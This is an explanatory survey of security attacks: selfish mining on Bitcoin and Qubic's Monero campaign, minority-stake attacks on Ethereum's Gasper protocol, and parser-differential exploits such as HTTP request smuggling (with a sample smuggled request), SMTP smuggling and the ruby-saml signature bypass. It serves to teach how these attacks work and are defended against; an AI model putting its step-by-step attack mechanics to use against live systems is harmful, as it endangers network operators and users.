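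*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) used a computer search to find the most profitable strategies. Unlike Eyal and Sirer's pool, a pool using these strategies sometimes keeps working on its secret chain after falling a block behind, in the hope of catching up. The improvement is modest. With 47.5% of the power and γ = 0, a pool earns 80.2% of the rewards instead of 78.3%.

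Random tie-breaking makes catching up more attractive. Under the old rule, miners stayed with the branch they heard of first, so a pool that drew level late won no support. With random choice, half of the other miners join it. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that this lowers the threshold from 25% to 23.2%. Random tie-breaking also helps badly connected pools, whose γ would otherwise be below 1/2.

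Their results also suggest that no threshold is completely safe. After accounting for network delays, they proved that a miner of any size sometimes gains by breaking the rules. However, the proof relies on the miner being narrowly behind in a long race between two branches, which would almost never happen to a small miner.

*Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) describes another proposal, made by Heilman in 2014, in which miners break ties by choosing the block with the more recent verifiable timestamp. A block that a pool had been hiding would usually be the older one, so it would lose the tie.

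### Why has the attack been so rare on Bitcoin?

Selfish mining loses money at first. In the example, the pool adds 341 blocks to the chain in the time it would have added 400 by mining honestly. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved in *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018) that no strategy earns more than honest mining until the puzzle's difficulty changes. The software estimates the network's computing power from the blocks in the chain and ignores orphans, so it underestimates the power and makes the puzzle too easy. The pool's larger share of the chain becomes a larger income only after this adjustment.

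By their formulas, the pool in the example would wait about 20 days for the first adjustment, instead of the usual 14, and then need another 14 days to recover its losses. A pool with 10% of the power and γ = 0.9 would need about ten weeks to break even. This objection changes when the profit arrives but does not refute the earlier results, which describe the long run.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed counting orphans when adjusting the difficulty. The pool in the example would then stay at 341 blocks and never recover its losses. This repair would be harder to introduce than random tie-breaking, because miners who calculated different difficulties would disagree about which blocks were valid.

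Detection might also deter a pool. An attack like the one in the example would orphan almost 30% of all blocks, which is hard to miss. Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could easily hide by publishing blocks from many addresses, but that would conceal only who was responsible. ScienceBlogs' *Is Bitcoin Currently Experiencing a Selfish Miner Attack?* (2014) examined the data two months after the strategy became public and answered "Probably not". Grunspan and Pérez-Marco add that if miners knew enough about a selfish pool to want to join it, the rest of the network would know enough to respond. This makes it less likely that a pool would grow to a majority unopposed.

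Another objection is that miners earn bitcoins, so an attack that frightened users away could lower the coin's price and cost a pool more than it gained. Eyal and Sirer accepted that some miners would protect the system by refusing to take part, but expected them to be few.

*Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* reports that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years. It also cites statistical evidence of the practice in other currencies, strongest for Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. Bitcoin's record fits all of these explanations, so it can't show which mattered most.

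### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025, a mining pool announced that it was using the strategy against Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. The pool belonged to Qubic, another blockchain network, which paid people to mine Monero, sold the coins and used the proceeds to support the price of its own token. The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* reports that Qubic's share of Monero mining rose from under 2% in mid-May to over 27%, and that Qubic planned to reach 51% in August.

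On 12 August, Qubic replaced six blocks of Monero's chain with its own. Coinspeaker's *Monero Goes 36 Hours Safe After Qubic Selfish Mining Attacks* reports 60 orphaned blocks in a day and says many exchanges stopped Monero deposits and withdrawals. Qubic declared a "51% takeover". According to Rekt News' *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*, a Qubic developer pointed out that Qubic had mined 63 blocks in a window of 122.

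That is weak evidence of a majority, because Monero's miners add a block about every two minutes, so 122 blocks take only about four hours. A count of accepted blocks can also exaggerate a selfish pool's mining power, as in the example where 40% of the power produced 48% of the chain.

In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) attributed 13,782 of 58,944 Monero blocks (23.4%), including orphans, to Qubic. Monero's blocks do not show who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined data from Monero's network, instructions that Qubic sent to its miners, blocks that Monero users had collected, and keys that Qubic later released to identify its rewards. Qubic's share exceeded 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

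Qubic did withhold blocks. Lee and Kim found ten periods of sustained orphaning, totaling about 430 hours. Qubic's blocks mostly had timestamps earlier than or similar to those of competing blocks, but tended to reach other miners later, as withheld blocks would. Qubic varied its strategy and sometimes published blocks earlier than Eyal and Sirer's rules require, apparently to avoid ties. At least 11 times, it mistakenly mined two competing blocks on top of the same earlier block, wasting its own work.

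Lee and Kim compared the number of blocks Qubic got into the chain with the number it could have expected from honest mining, and found that its campaign did not increase its mining rewards.

| | Accepted blocks | Expected from honest mining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten withholding periods | 3,239 | 3,650 | −11% |
| Gaps after each period | 7,806 | 7,855 | −0.6% |
| Total | 11,045 | 11,505 | −4.0% |

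Monero adjusts its mining difficulty continuously, so a selfish miner there benefits sooner than on Bitcoin. Lee and Kim estimate that lower difficulty gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks during the gaps. Without those blocks, its total loss would have been about 8%.

These losses agree with the theory. Qubic averaged 28.3% of the power during the ten periods, and γ was close to zero, so the pool was below the threshold of 1/3. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that such a pool would mine 24.6% of the accepted blocks. Qubic mined 25.8%, partly because it won more ties than expected. The campaign is therefore good evidence that selfish mining fails below the threshold, but it did not test a pool large or well connected enough to profit.

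Qubic may have wanted something other than mining rewards, such as publicity or a profit from damaging Monero, which researchers call a "Goldfinger attack". Neither benefit is visible in the prices between 1 August and 17 October, when Monero fell by only 1.0% and Qubic's token fell by 43%. According to The Defiant's *Qubic Overtakes Monero’s Hash Rate in Live “51% Takeover Demo”*, Qubic argued that people who valued anonymity had no alternative to Monero. If so, the fear of a falling price deters attacks on Monero less than it seems to deter attacks on Bitcoin.

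Monero's users countered by monitoring Qubic's network, reconstructing its secret blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages, then by leaving out the transactions needed to complete a block. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the early publication reduced Qubic's rewards.

Some Monero developers suggested "detective mining", in which other miners use the information a public pool gives its members to build on the pool's secret chain. But these miners would not know which transactions the hidden blocks contained, so they could not safely add transactions to their own blocks. If the pool refused to release the hidden blocks, payments could stall. Another option is to replace mining with proof of stake, in which participants put up coins instead of computing power, but a minority can also attack Ethereum's version.

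## How can a minority of validators attack Ethereum's consensus design?

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ether, switched from mining to proof of stake in September 2022. Anyone who wants to help run it deposits at least 32 ether per validator, and the protocol takes part of that deposit if the validator provably breaks certain rules. Before the switch, researchers found that validators with a small share of the deposits could stop payments from becoming final or remove other validators' blocks.

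### Validators, slots and the two parts of Gasper

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. For each slot, the protocol randomly picks one validator, the proposer, to publish a block. It also assigns 1/32 of all validators to a committee. Committee members vote when they receive the block, or four seconds into the slot if none has arrived.

*Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) sets out Gasper, the protocol that turns these votes into a single chain. It has two parts:

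- LMD GHOST chooses the current chain. Wherever the chain forks, validators follow the branch with more votes. A vote for a block also counts for every block before it, and only each validator's latest vote counts.
- Casper FFG makes blocks final. Each vote also names a checkpoint, normally the first block of an epoch. A checkpoint becomes justified when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it, and final when they justify the next one too.

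LMD GHOST lets the chain grow even if many validators are offline, while Casper FFG protects older blocks even if the network splits in two. Reversing a finalized block would require validators holding at least a third of the stake to commit punishable offences.

Validators can choose among several independently written programs, called clients, including Lighthouse, Prysm, Teku and Nimbus. All of them must follow both rules, because clients that computed different results from the same votes would end up on different chains. If either rule has a flaw, every client that follows it has the same flaw, and validators cannot avoid it by switching clients.

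### The balancing attack

Neu, Tas and Tse (2020), in *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols*, showed how an attacker could keep honest validators evenly split between two chains:

1. The attacker proposes the first block of an epoch, but makes two conflicting versions, Left and Right. Half of the committee sees Left first and votes for it, and the other half votes for Right.
2. Some of the attacker's validators hold back their votes. Just before the next committee votes, the attacker sends a withheld vote for Left to half of its members and one for Right to the rest. Each half sees its own chain one vote ahead and votes for it.
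3. Both withheld votes soon reach everyone, which restores the tie. The attacker repeats step 2 in every slot.
4. In later epochs, the attacker only has to persuade each validator to repeat its previous vote.

Neither chain ever gets two-thirds of the votes, so nothing becomes final.

The attack needs very little stake. It is enough for the attacker to have six validators in the first slot, five in each of the next 30 and three in the last, or 159 in total. If there are hundreds of thousands of validators, an attacker who controls 1% of them will almost always have enough in every slot. The attacker then waits to be the first proposer in an epoch, which takes about 11 hours on average.

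Controlling the timing is harder, because the attacker must deliver messages to chosen validators just before they vote, leaving them no time to share those messages with each other. Neu and colleagues analysed and simulated the attack under these conditions. The attack did not contradict the Gasper paper's proof that blocks would keep becoming final, because that proof assumed random message delays. Ethereum's developers considered such precise control unrealistic and launched the proof-of-stake chain shortly afterwards, initially alongside the existing mining-based chain.

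*Three Attacks on Proof-of-Stake Ethereum* (Schwarz-Schilling, Neu and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for that control. Measurements of how messages spread through a replica of Ethereum's network showed that an attacker could predict fairly accurately when a message would reach half of the validators. In a simulation, an attacker with 15% of the stake could stall finality without committing a punishable offence. The attacker must wait until it is chosen to propose the first two blocks of an epoch, which would take a little under five hours on average. Interference with message delivery may also be more realistic than the developers thought. *Routing Attacks in Ethereum PoS* (Doumanidis and Apostolaki) presented a way to infer where validators connect to the Internet, and described attacks that exploit weaknesses in Internet routing.

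### Removing a block with one vote

In a reorganisation, or reorg, validators abandon blocks they had been building on. An attacker who causes one may profit by copying valuable trades from the abandoned block but, unlike a selfish miner in Bitcoin, doesn't earn extra block rewards.

Removing a block after seeing it is very difficult. In the talk *The game of reorgs in proof of stake Ethereum*, Schwarz-Schilling (2022) explained that the attacker would need about two-thirds of a committee, and that even someone with 65% of all stake would control that large a share in only 0.05% of slots. Preparing the attack in advance takes far less stake. *Low-cost attacks on Ethereum 2.0 by sub-1/3 stakeholders* (2021) introduced this approach and estimated that an attacker with 30% of the stake could delay finality by about 19 minutes every hour. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues then reduced the requirement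 for a one-block reorg to a proposer and a single vote.

Suppose each committee has 100 members:

1. In slot 1, the attacker builds block A but keeps it secret, and casts one secret vote for it. The other 99 members see nothing new and vote for the previous block.
2. In slot 2, an honest proposer builds block B on that same previous block. The attacker immediately releases A and the secret vote.
3. The 99 votes count equally for A and B, since both descend from the previous block. A is therefore one vote ahead, and the committee votes for it. The next proposer builds on A, and B is lost.

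A has to reach most of the committee before B does, which is feasible if the attacker releases A from many points in the network. In October 2021, an attacker with 200 of the 230,000 validators would have had a better than 99.6% chance of being in a position to do this on any given day.

Proposer boost is Ethereum's defence. If a block arrives in the first four seconds of its slot, clients give it extra weight, now equal to 40% of a committee. The extra weight lasts until the slot ends, by which time the committee has voted. The table shows the weights when the committee chooses between the attacker's branch and the honest block.

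| Attacker's secret votes | Boost | Attacker's branch | Honest block | Committee votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | None | 1 | 0 | Attacker |
| 1 vote | 40 | 1 | 40 | Honest block |
| 20 votes from one slot | 40 | 20 | 40 | Honest block |
| 25 votes from each of two slots | 40 | 50 | 40 | Attacker |

The boost also breaks the ties in the original balancing attack, because a timely block puts one chain well ahead for everyone. But a large attacker who proposes two blocks in a row can save up enough votes to overcome the boost, as the last row shows.

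### Why the boost is 40%

A bigger boost would stop more of these attacks, but malicious proposers receive it too. *Proposer Boost considerations* describes a "sandwich" attack that the specification's original 70% boost made possible. An attacker with 10% of the stake proposes the blocks before and after an honest one. If each slot has 100 votes, the honest block gets 90. The attacker keeps the first block secret, then publishes it together with a second block built on top. That branch has 20 votes from two slots plus a boost of 70, which also makes 90. With a 40% boost, the attacker's total would be 60.

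Let β be the attacker's share of the stake and W the boost, as a fraction of a committee. To protect a block from an attacker who controls two nearby slots, W must satisfy:

2β < W < 1 − 3β

The left side stops an attacker who saves up votes from two slots in a row, and the right side stops the sandwich. Both conditions can hold only if β is below 20%, and at that limit W is 40%. An attacker with 20% of the stake would propose two blocks in a row about once every 25 blocks, so this case matters in practice. Longer runs are rarer but could let attackers with less stake succeed.

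The developers considered three other values before reaching 40%. According to eth2book's *Part 3*, an annotated guide to the specification, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin first discussed 25%. The 70% figure followed in November 2021 with no recorded rationale. Developers reduced it to 33% on 9 May 2022 and raised it to 40% eleven days later, after finding an error in the calculation.

The 20% limit is not very reassuring. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) puts Lido, the largest staking pool, at 27.8% of the stake in October 2024, although many separate operators run its validators. An attacker might also buy votes. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) analyses programs on the blockchain that automatically pay validators to vote as the attacker wants. By its formula, a sandwich attack works if the attacker and the bribed validators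 together have more than 20% of the stake. An attacker with 10% would need to bribe about one in nine of the other validators. This result is theoretical and assumes that validators would take the money.

### Contradictory votes

*Two Attacks On Proof-of-Stake GHOST/Ethereum* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2022) described a way around the boost before any client had released it for the main network. A client counts only each validator's latest vote, and if it receives two votes from the same validator for the same slot, it keeps the first to arrive. An attacker can therefore vote for both chains and arrange for different validators to receive different votes first.

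In the worked example, each committee has 100 members, the attacker controls 20 of them and the boost is 70. The attacker proposes five blocks in a row, which happens about twice a day with that much stake. Over the first four slots, the attacker secretly builds both Left and Right and collects 80 votes for each. In the fifth, the attacker releases them so that half of the honest validators count 80 votes for Left and none for Right, while the other half count the reverse. If an honest proposer then extends Left, the boost raises Left to 150 in the first group's count. In the second group's count, Left has only 70 against Right's 80. Each group therefore votes for its own chain, and the split continues.

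Developers fixed this by making clients ignore validators proven to have voted twice. The contradictory votes are the proof, and they soon reach everyone. In the example, clients would drop all 80 of the attacker's votes from both counts, and those validators would also lose part of their deposits.

Abandoning the latest-vote rule could have exposed Ethereum to another attack. Neu and colleagues showed that without the rule, an attacker could reuse secret blocks in several conflicting versions. In their example of this "avalanche" attack, six secret blocks displace 12 honest ones. They also simulated the attack, which doesn't work directly on Ethereum because of the latest-vote rule.

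### The reorganisation of May 2022

Client developers released the boost at different times in April and May 2022, and users chose when to upgrade. In April, in a thread begun the year before, the Lighthouse developer michaelsproul (2021) argued that a gradual rollout was safe. He estimated that validators using the boost would miss only 0.45% more votes until others upgraded. On a test network, however, only about 59% of his deliberate attempts to replace late blocks had succeeded, and he thought the failures were due to validators that did not apply the boost.

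On 25 May, the live network discarded seven blocks. Monnot (2022), in *Visualising the 7-block reorg on the Ethereum beacon chain*, reconstructed what happened, using the last two digits of each slot number:

1. Block 74 was late and arrived at about the same time as block 75, which created a fork.
2. Validators with the boost voted for 75 because it was on time. Those without it, a slight majority, voted for 74.
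3. The next proposers should have built on 74, which had more votes. But some clients had a known bug that made them use the previous slot's calculation, in which 75 still had its boost. Blocks 76 to 81 therefore extended 75.
4. In each of these slots, validators with the boost supported the newest block and the others kept voting for 74.
5. The proposer of block 82 did the calculation correctly and built on 74. Both groups of validators now agreed, and blocks 75 to 81 were lost.

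The reorg involved no attacker and did not delay finality. The bug in step 3 was an ordinary implementation flaw, but it did lasting damage only because the validators were running different configurations. Monnot concluded that the reorg would not have happened if they had all used the same one.

Earlier repairs, such as randomizing a DNS resolver's ports or patching a Wi-Fi client, made each system safer as soon as its owner updated it, whatever everyone else did. But the boost changed how validators reach a joint decision, so a partial rollout produced the kind of split it was meant to prevent. According to eth2book, client teams have coordinated later changes to the rule more closely.

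### New attacks on the repaired design

Other attacks exploit the connection between Gasper's two parts. Before counting votes, a client discards any branch that disagrees with it about the latest justified checkpoint. Clients used to update a branch's checkpoint only at the end of an epoch, even if it had gathered enough votes earlier. eth2book explains how the first proposer of a new epoch could use this delay by building on an earlier block that already had enough votes behind it. This gave the proposer's branch a newer checkpoint, so clients discarded the competing branch as out of date, which could remove up to nine honest blocks.

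The Capella upgrade fixed this in 2023. But *Available Attestation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) reports that the new rule allowed a "staircase" attack, and that the next fix, in the Deneb upgrade, only made that attack harder to repeat. *Max Attestation Matters* (Zhang, Li and Duan, 2024) had described an attack that would leave honest validators with 28.9% of their fair rewards.

*Staircase Attack-II in Ethereum PoS*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, proposes making the honest validators in an epoch's first slot vote for a different checkpoint from the rest. One reader objected that a single slot has too few votes to matter. Those votes could matter if the attacker has almost a third of the stake and doesn't vote. If honest validators have 67% of the stake, losing one thirty-second of their votes leaves 64.9%, just short of the required two-thirds.

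Many of these attacks depend on a favorable random selection of block proposers, which an attacker may be able to influence. The selection uses a random value that proposers contribute to through their blocks, so a proposer near the end of an epoch can withhold a block if that gives a better result. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) models how much a proposer could gain. *Liveness attack in Ethereum PoS protocol using RANDAO manipulation* combines this manipulation with repeated reorgs. In theory, the resulting chain contains only the attacker's blocks, so the attacker decides which payments go through.

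### Proposed replacements

According to *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026), Ethereum still used LMD GHOST with the boost in 2026. Researchers have proposed both modifying this design and replacing it completely.

Available Attestation would keep the committees but change how clients choose a chain. A block would count as stable if it had votes from at least a third of its committee, and clients would prefer the chain with the most stable blocks. If the attacker has less than a third, at least one honest validator must have seen any stable block, so a secret block cannot qualify. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents reorgs as long as messages arrive within a known time. They also added it to the Prysm client, where it withstood five types of reorg attack. They measured little loss of speed in tests with up to 16,384 validators, far fewer than Ethereum has. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025)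 submitted it as a draft change to Ethereum in *EIP-7942*. *Glamsterdam headliner proposal*, which nominated it for an upgrade, calls the existing repairs "band-aid solutions".

Goldfish, a replacement for LMD GHOST, makes votes expire almost immediately, so an attacker can't save them up. It has proofs of security, but they assume that messages arrive promptly. eth2book quotes one of Goldfish's designers warning that a single slot of serious delay could undo blocks that users thought were confirmed. Proposer boost is less elegant, but in a slow network it only stops helping.

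*Majorum* (D'Amato, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing both parts of Gasper. In good conditions, its design finalizes a block in three slots instead of 64, or 36 seconds instead of about 13 minutes at today's slot length. The paper proves that final blocks stay final even if the network splits, as long as attackers have less than a third of the stake, but the newest blocks are safe only while messages arrive on time. Every active validator votes in every slot, so attackers no longer gain an advantage by adding saved votes to those of a small committee. The network must then handle 32 times as many votes per slot as Ethereum does now, though.

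## When does having several implementations create the vulnerability?

In May 2022, Ethereum's validators abandoned seven blocks because their programs counted the same votes differently. That was an accident, but attackers can cause such disagreements on purpose. Any program that receives data needs a parser, the part that works out what the incoming bytes mean. A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same input differently. It is most dangerous when one program checks the input and another acts on it, because an attacker can write a message that passes the first program's check and does damage in the second.

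Diversity creates the vulnerability in a parser differential, where two different programs interpret the same message differently. Each program may behave sensibly on its own, and two copies of either one would interpret every message the same way. With WEP and Logjam, diversity failed to help because every program followed the same faulty rule.

### One request with two lengths

Large websites usually have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to back-end servers. To save time, it sends many visitors' requests one after another over a single connection, so the back end must work out where each one ends. HTTP/1.1 has two ways to mark this. The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes in the request's body. The Transfer-Encoding header can announce that the body comes in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero at the end. PortSwigger's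 *HTTP request smuggling* gives an example much like this one, which uses both:

```
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Length: 13
Transfer-Encoding: chunked

0

SMUGGLED
```

Each line break takes two bytes, so the 0, two line breaks and the word SMUGGLED total 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 bytes. A front end that uses Content-Length forwards all of this as one request. A back end that uses Transfer-Encoding finds a chunk of size zero, ends the request there, and treats SMUGGLED as the start of the next request, which may come from someone else.

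A real attacker would replace SMUGGLED with the beginning of a request and leave its last header unfinished, as in the TLS renegotiation attack. The next visitor's request then completes it. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, twice used request smuggling to compromise PayPal's login page.

The specification requires a server to ignore Content-Length if both headers are present (quoted in Kettle, 2019, *HTTP Desync Attacks*), so the front end in the example broke the rule. According to PortSwigger, some servers do not support Transfer-Encoding in requests, and others overlook it if the attacker disguises it, for example with a space before the colon.

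In *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, Kettle (2025) blames the protocol for these flaws, though they look like ordinary implementation flaws. HTTP/1.1 separates requests only by their stated lengths, so a tiny bug can have severe consequences. One such bug inside Cloudflare's network exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover, though Cloudflare fixed it within hours of the report.

Two servers can parse the same request differently even when both follow the standard. The current standard permits but does not require a recipient to accept a line feed alone as the end of a line. A server that accepts it and one that does not can therefore differ on where a request's headers end. Testing either server alone would not reveal the problem.

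HTTP/2 has a single built-in way to give a request's length, so a site that uses it all the way to the back end avoids the problem. But many front ends translate HTTP/2 into HTTP/1.1 for the back end. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because it adds another way for servers to differ on a request's length.

### Where does an email end?

SMTP, the protocol for sending email, normally marks the end of a message with a dot on a line by itself. A line break should consist of two characters, a carriage return (CR) and a line feed (LF), but some programs also accept one of them alone. SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023) describes how the researcher Timo Longin sent a message containing LF, dot, CR, LF through the email provider GMX. GMX's server passed that sequence on as ordinary text, but some receiving servers took it as the end of the message and read the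 text after it as commands to deliver a second email, with a sender of Longin's choice.

The forged email passed SPF, a check in which each domain lists the servers allowed to send its mail, because it had come from GMX's server. Longin could use this method to pose as a sender from any of about 1.35 million domains. Microsoft's Exchange Online had a similar gap that covered millions more domains, but the attack worked there only if the receiving server did not support BDAT, an optional command that states a message's length in advance. An Internet-wide search found about 886,000 such servers running Postfix or Sendmail.

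The specifications were clear about line endings. Since 2008, one standard had forbidden receivers to accept LF alone as a line ending, "even in the name of improved robustness", and another had forbidden senders to put a separate CR or LF in a message. The attack worked only if both the sending and receiving software handled these characters laxly, so each vendor could blame the other. Microsoft rated the problem moderate, partly because it depended on the recipient's server, and Cisco called its own email gateway's behaviour a feature. CERT/CC quotes the Postfix developer Wietse Venema, who said the attack involved a "COMPOSITION of two email services".

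This also confused the disclosure. Other vendors on CERT/CC's platform raised no objections, so SEC Consult published in December 2023. It later admitted that it had misjudged how widespread the problem was. *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found 19 public and 1,577 private email services still vulnerable to the attack or to new variants.

### Two parsers in one login check

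The two parsers can also be inside one program. SAML is a standard that lets people use one account to log in to many services. An identity provider sends the service an XML document containing a statement of who the user is, a hash (a short fingerprint) of that statement, and a signature covering the hash. The service must check that the hash matches the statement and that the signature matches the hash.

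The library ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, for different parts of this check. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains the resulting flaw, which became public in March 2025. In simplified form, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker copies a genuine signature, and the block containing the hash it covers, from any document the identity provider has signed. The attacker's own login will do.
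2. The attacker writes a new statement that names an administrator, and calculates its hash.
3. The attacker arranges the document so that Nokogiri finds the genuine block and REXML finds one with the new hash.
4. The library checks the genuine signature against the genuine block, which succeeds. It then compares the new statement with the new hash, which also succeeds.

The library never checks that the hash it compared is the one the provider signed, so it logs the attacker in as the administrator. In an N-version system, each parser would have done the entire check, and a mismatch between their results would have raised an alarm. Ruby-saml used each parser for only part of the check, so it had no results to compare. GitHub notes that even with two parsers, the library would have been safe if it had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had verified.

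The first fix kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken compatibility with existing software. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* reports a new attack that bypassed one of the patched versions by again making the two parsers find different signatures. The attack also deliberately triggered an error that made Nokogiri return an empty string, whose hash anyone can calculate. Some PHP libraries mishandled the same error, but XMLSec and Shibboleth's xmlsectool did not.

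### Archives and filenames

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one of 14 types of ambiguity. The test files were deliberately ambiguous, so this does not mean that parsers often disagree about ordinary archives. But an attacker can choose an ambiguous file, and an email gateway might then scan one set of contents while the recipient's program opens another. The researchers also altered signed Java packages that still passed the signature check in Spring Boot, a popular framework.

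They blame an imprecise specification. In a report on archive flaws in Python, Alpha-Omega (2025) adds that backward compatibility keeps old features and bugs in use for a long time.

Sometimes one of the conflicting implementations is the operating system. In November 2026, CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* described programs that compare filenames byte by byte, although the Mac's file system treats "ß" and "ss" as the same. If a program forbids changes to class.txt, an attacker can request a write to claß.txt instead. The program allows it because the names differ, and the file system overwrites class.txt. The list of affected software includes libarchive, which handles archives, and Deno, which runs JavaScript. CERT/CC advises developers to compare names by the file system's rules. The Apache Commons project rejected a report about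 its compression library, arguing that any flaw would be in programs that used the library.

### When can anyone check that two parsers agree?

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that a format's design determines whether anyone can check that its parsers agree. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, and the parser as a machine that decides which inputs belong to that language.

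Parsers for the simplest languages, called regular, need only a fixed number of states. To compare two such parsers, a computer can feed both the same symbols and track which pair of states they are in. If one has 10 states and the other 12, there are at most 120 pairs. The computer checks every pair the parsers can reach, looking for one where one parser accepts the input and the other rejects it. If there is none, the two parsers accept exactly the same inputs, of any length.

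The question is therefore decidable, so some algorithm always finds the right answer. It is also decidable for deterministic context-free languages, which allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, but never require the parser to guess how to continue. For richer languages it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of grammars. A search may still find an input on which two parsers disagree, but failing to find one does not prove that they always agree.

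Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to choose the simplest language that will do the job, and to generate parsers from a formal grammar instead of writing them by hand. They cite research done with Dan Kaminsky on website certificates. If a certificate contained several names, OpenSSL returned only the first, while Internet Explorer also accepted later ones. An attacker could put their own site's name first and a bank's second.

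The mathematical result helps only if a parser's behaviour is known to match a simple grammar, and a handwritten parser is a general program even when its format is simple. Parsers can also accept the same input and interpret it differently, as REXML and Nokogiri did, so a good format must also give every accepted input only one meaning. Sassaman and colleagues recommend JSON, a common data format, but JSON parsers can disagree about which value counts when a field appears twice. This matters for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

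### Postel's advice

Many parsers are lenient because Jon Postel, who edited the early Internet specifications, recommended it. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, he advised that programs be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) point out in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that Postel acknowledged, in the sentence just before this advice, that people might interpret the specification differently. The advice suited a young network because getting a protocol into use mattered far more than perfecting its document, and tolerant receivers let programs communicate while the specifications were still vague.

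Tolerating faulty messages causes problems over time, because the sender's developers may never notice the fault. Anyone who writes a new program must then accept the same fault, which becomes part of the protocol in practice. For example, some TLS servers dropped the connection if a ClientHello ended with an empty extension, so client developers had to avoid this. Thomson and Schinazi would rather have programs stop with a clear error, so that someone fixes the fault. Sassaman and colleagues also object on security grounds, because tolerance makes parsers behave less consistently.

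RFC 9413 did not settle the dispute. Its advice depends on people being able to update their software, which is sometimes impossible. The Internet Architecture Board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", and some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere. When Kettle reported that Amazon's cloud load balancer passed on certain malformed headers, Amazon already knew, but kept the behaviour to avoid breaking very old clients. Its customers can choose stricter settings.

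The history of the routing protocol BGP suggests that leniency is much safer if the specification defines it and every program is lenient in the same way. BGP's specification required a router to reset its connection after an invalid update, but many routers responded less drastically. In 2015, a new standard set out what to do about each kind of error.

### Finding bugs by comparing programs

Testers use disagreement in differential testing, where they run several programs on the same inputs and investigate any differences. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, whereas Knight and Leveson needed a reference program. ZipDiff, a tool by You and colleagues, repeatedly altered ZIP files and compared what the 50 parsers extracted. In *dippy_gram*, Kallus and Smith (2023) found numerous bugs by comparing the output of Python programs that parse web addresses.

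Eckhardt and Lee's θ, the proportion of possible programs that fail on an input, shows why many programs help. Suppose that all the failing programs would give the same wrong answer. If testers pick n programs independently, the chance that the input exposes a disagreement is:

P(disagreement) = 1 − θⁿ − (1 − θ)ⁿ

For θ = 0.02, the chance that the programs disagree is about 4% with two programs and 64% with fifty. Extra programs therefore keep improving testing long after they stop reducing the chance of total failure. But for a flaw that the specification requires, θ is 1 and the chance of disagreement is zero, so differential testing misses it, just as N-variant systems do.

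Attackers can use the same method. One of the researchers who broke ruby-saml used an automatic testing tool to help find a suitable disagreement. Kettle's tools and techniques for finding disagreements between live web servers earned more than $200,000 in rewards from vendors in two weeks.

### Stricter rules, rejection or a shared parser

A stricter specification helps most if it removes the opportunity for implementations to disagree. Email's rules on line endings had been strict for 15 years when Longin got around them. Stating a message's length once, as HTTP/2 and BDAT do, leaves much less to interpret, but every system in the chain has to adopt the new design.

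An operator can reject doubtful input without waiting for anyone else, though some old clients will stop working. Repairing the input is riskier. By default, Cisco's email gateway converted each lone CR into a proper line break. This turned a harmless CR, dot, CR sequence into the genuine end-of-message marker that the attack needed. SEC Consult changed its own gateway to pass such characters on unchanged, because the mail server behind it ignored them.

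Using the same parser for the check and the action removes the differential, but a bug in that parser then affects both steps. If a whole industry adopts the parser, the result could resemble Heartbleed. Within one product, sharing a parser is usually still better, because a shared parser might have a serious bug, but two different parsers will almost certainly disagree about something, judging by ZIP. Competing products can still use different parsers, so that a bug in one does not affect them all. For email, the sender and receiver usually belong to different organisations and cannot agree on a parser, so the receiver has to rely on rejecting anything doubtful.

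## Should a protocol let its users negotiate their cryptography?

Most secure protocols let the two parties choose their algorithms during the handshake. Attackers have interfered with that choice, as in Logjam, so some designers build a single fixed set of algorithms into the protocol. Such a protocol is vulnerable if someone finds a weakness in one of its algorithms. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet.

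### The case for replaceable algorithms

Russ Housley's *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696, 2015) gives the IETF's advice. Algorithms weaken as computers get faster and researchers find better attacks. The cipher DES became a US standard in 1977 with 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. If a protocol has no way to replace a broken algorithm, everyone has to replace the protocol, as happened with WEP, whose packets had no field for naming a better cipher or checksum.

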